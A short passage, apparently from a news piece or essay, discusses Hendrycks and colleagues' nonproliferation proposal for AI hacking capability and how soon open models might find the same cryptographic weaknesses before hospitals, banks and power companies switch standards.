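Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider nonproliferation a permanent solution. They want governments to use the time it gains to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The discoveries in cryptography show that this time may be short. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027 to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. If open models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, one that could find the same weaknesses might appear at about the same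 time, or somewhat later because the companies' models were still unreleased. Hospitals, banks and power companies that take longer to switch would still be exposed.
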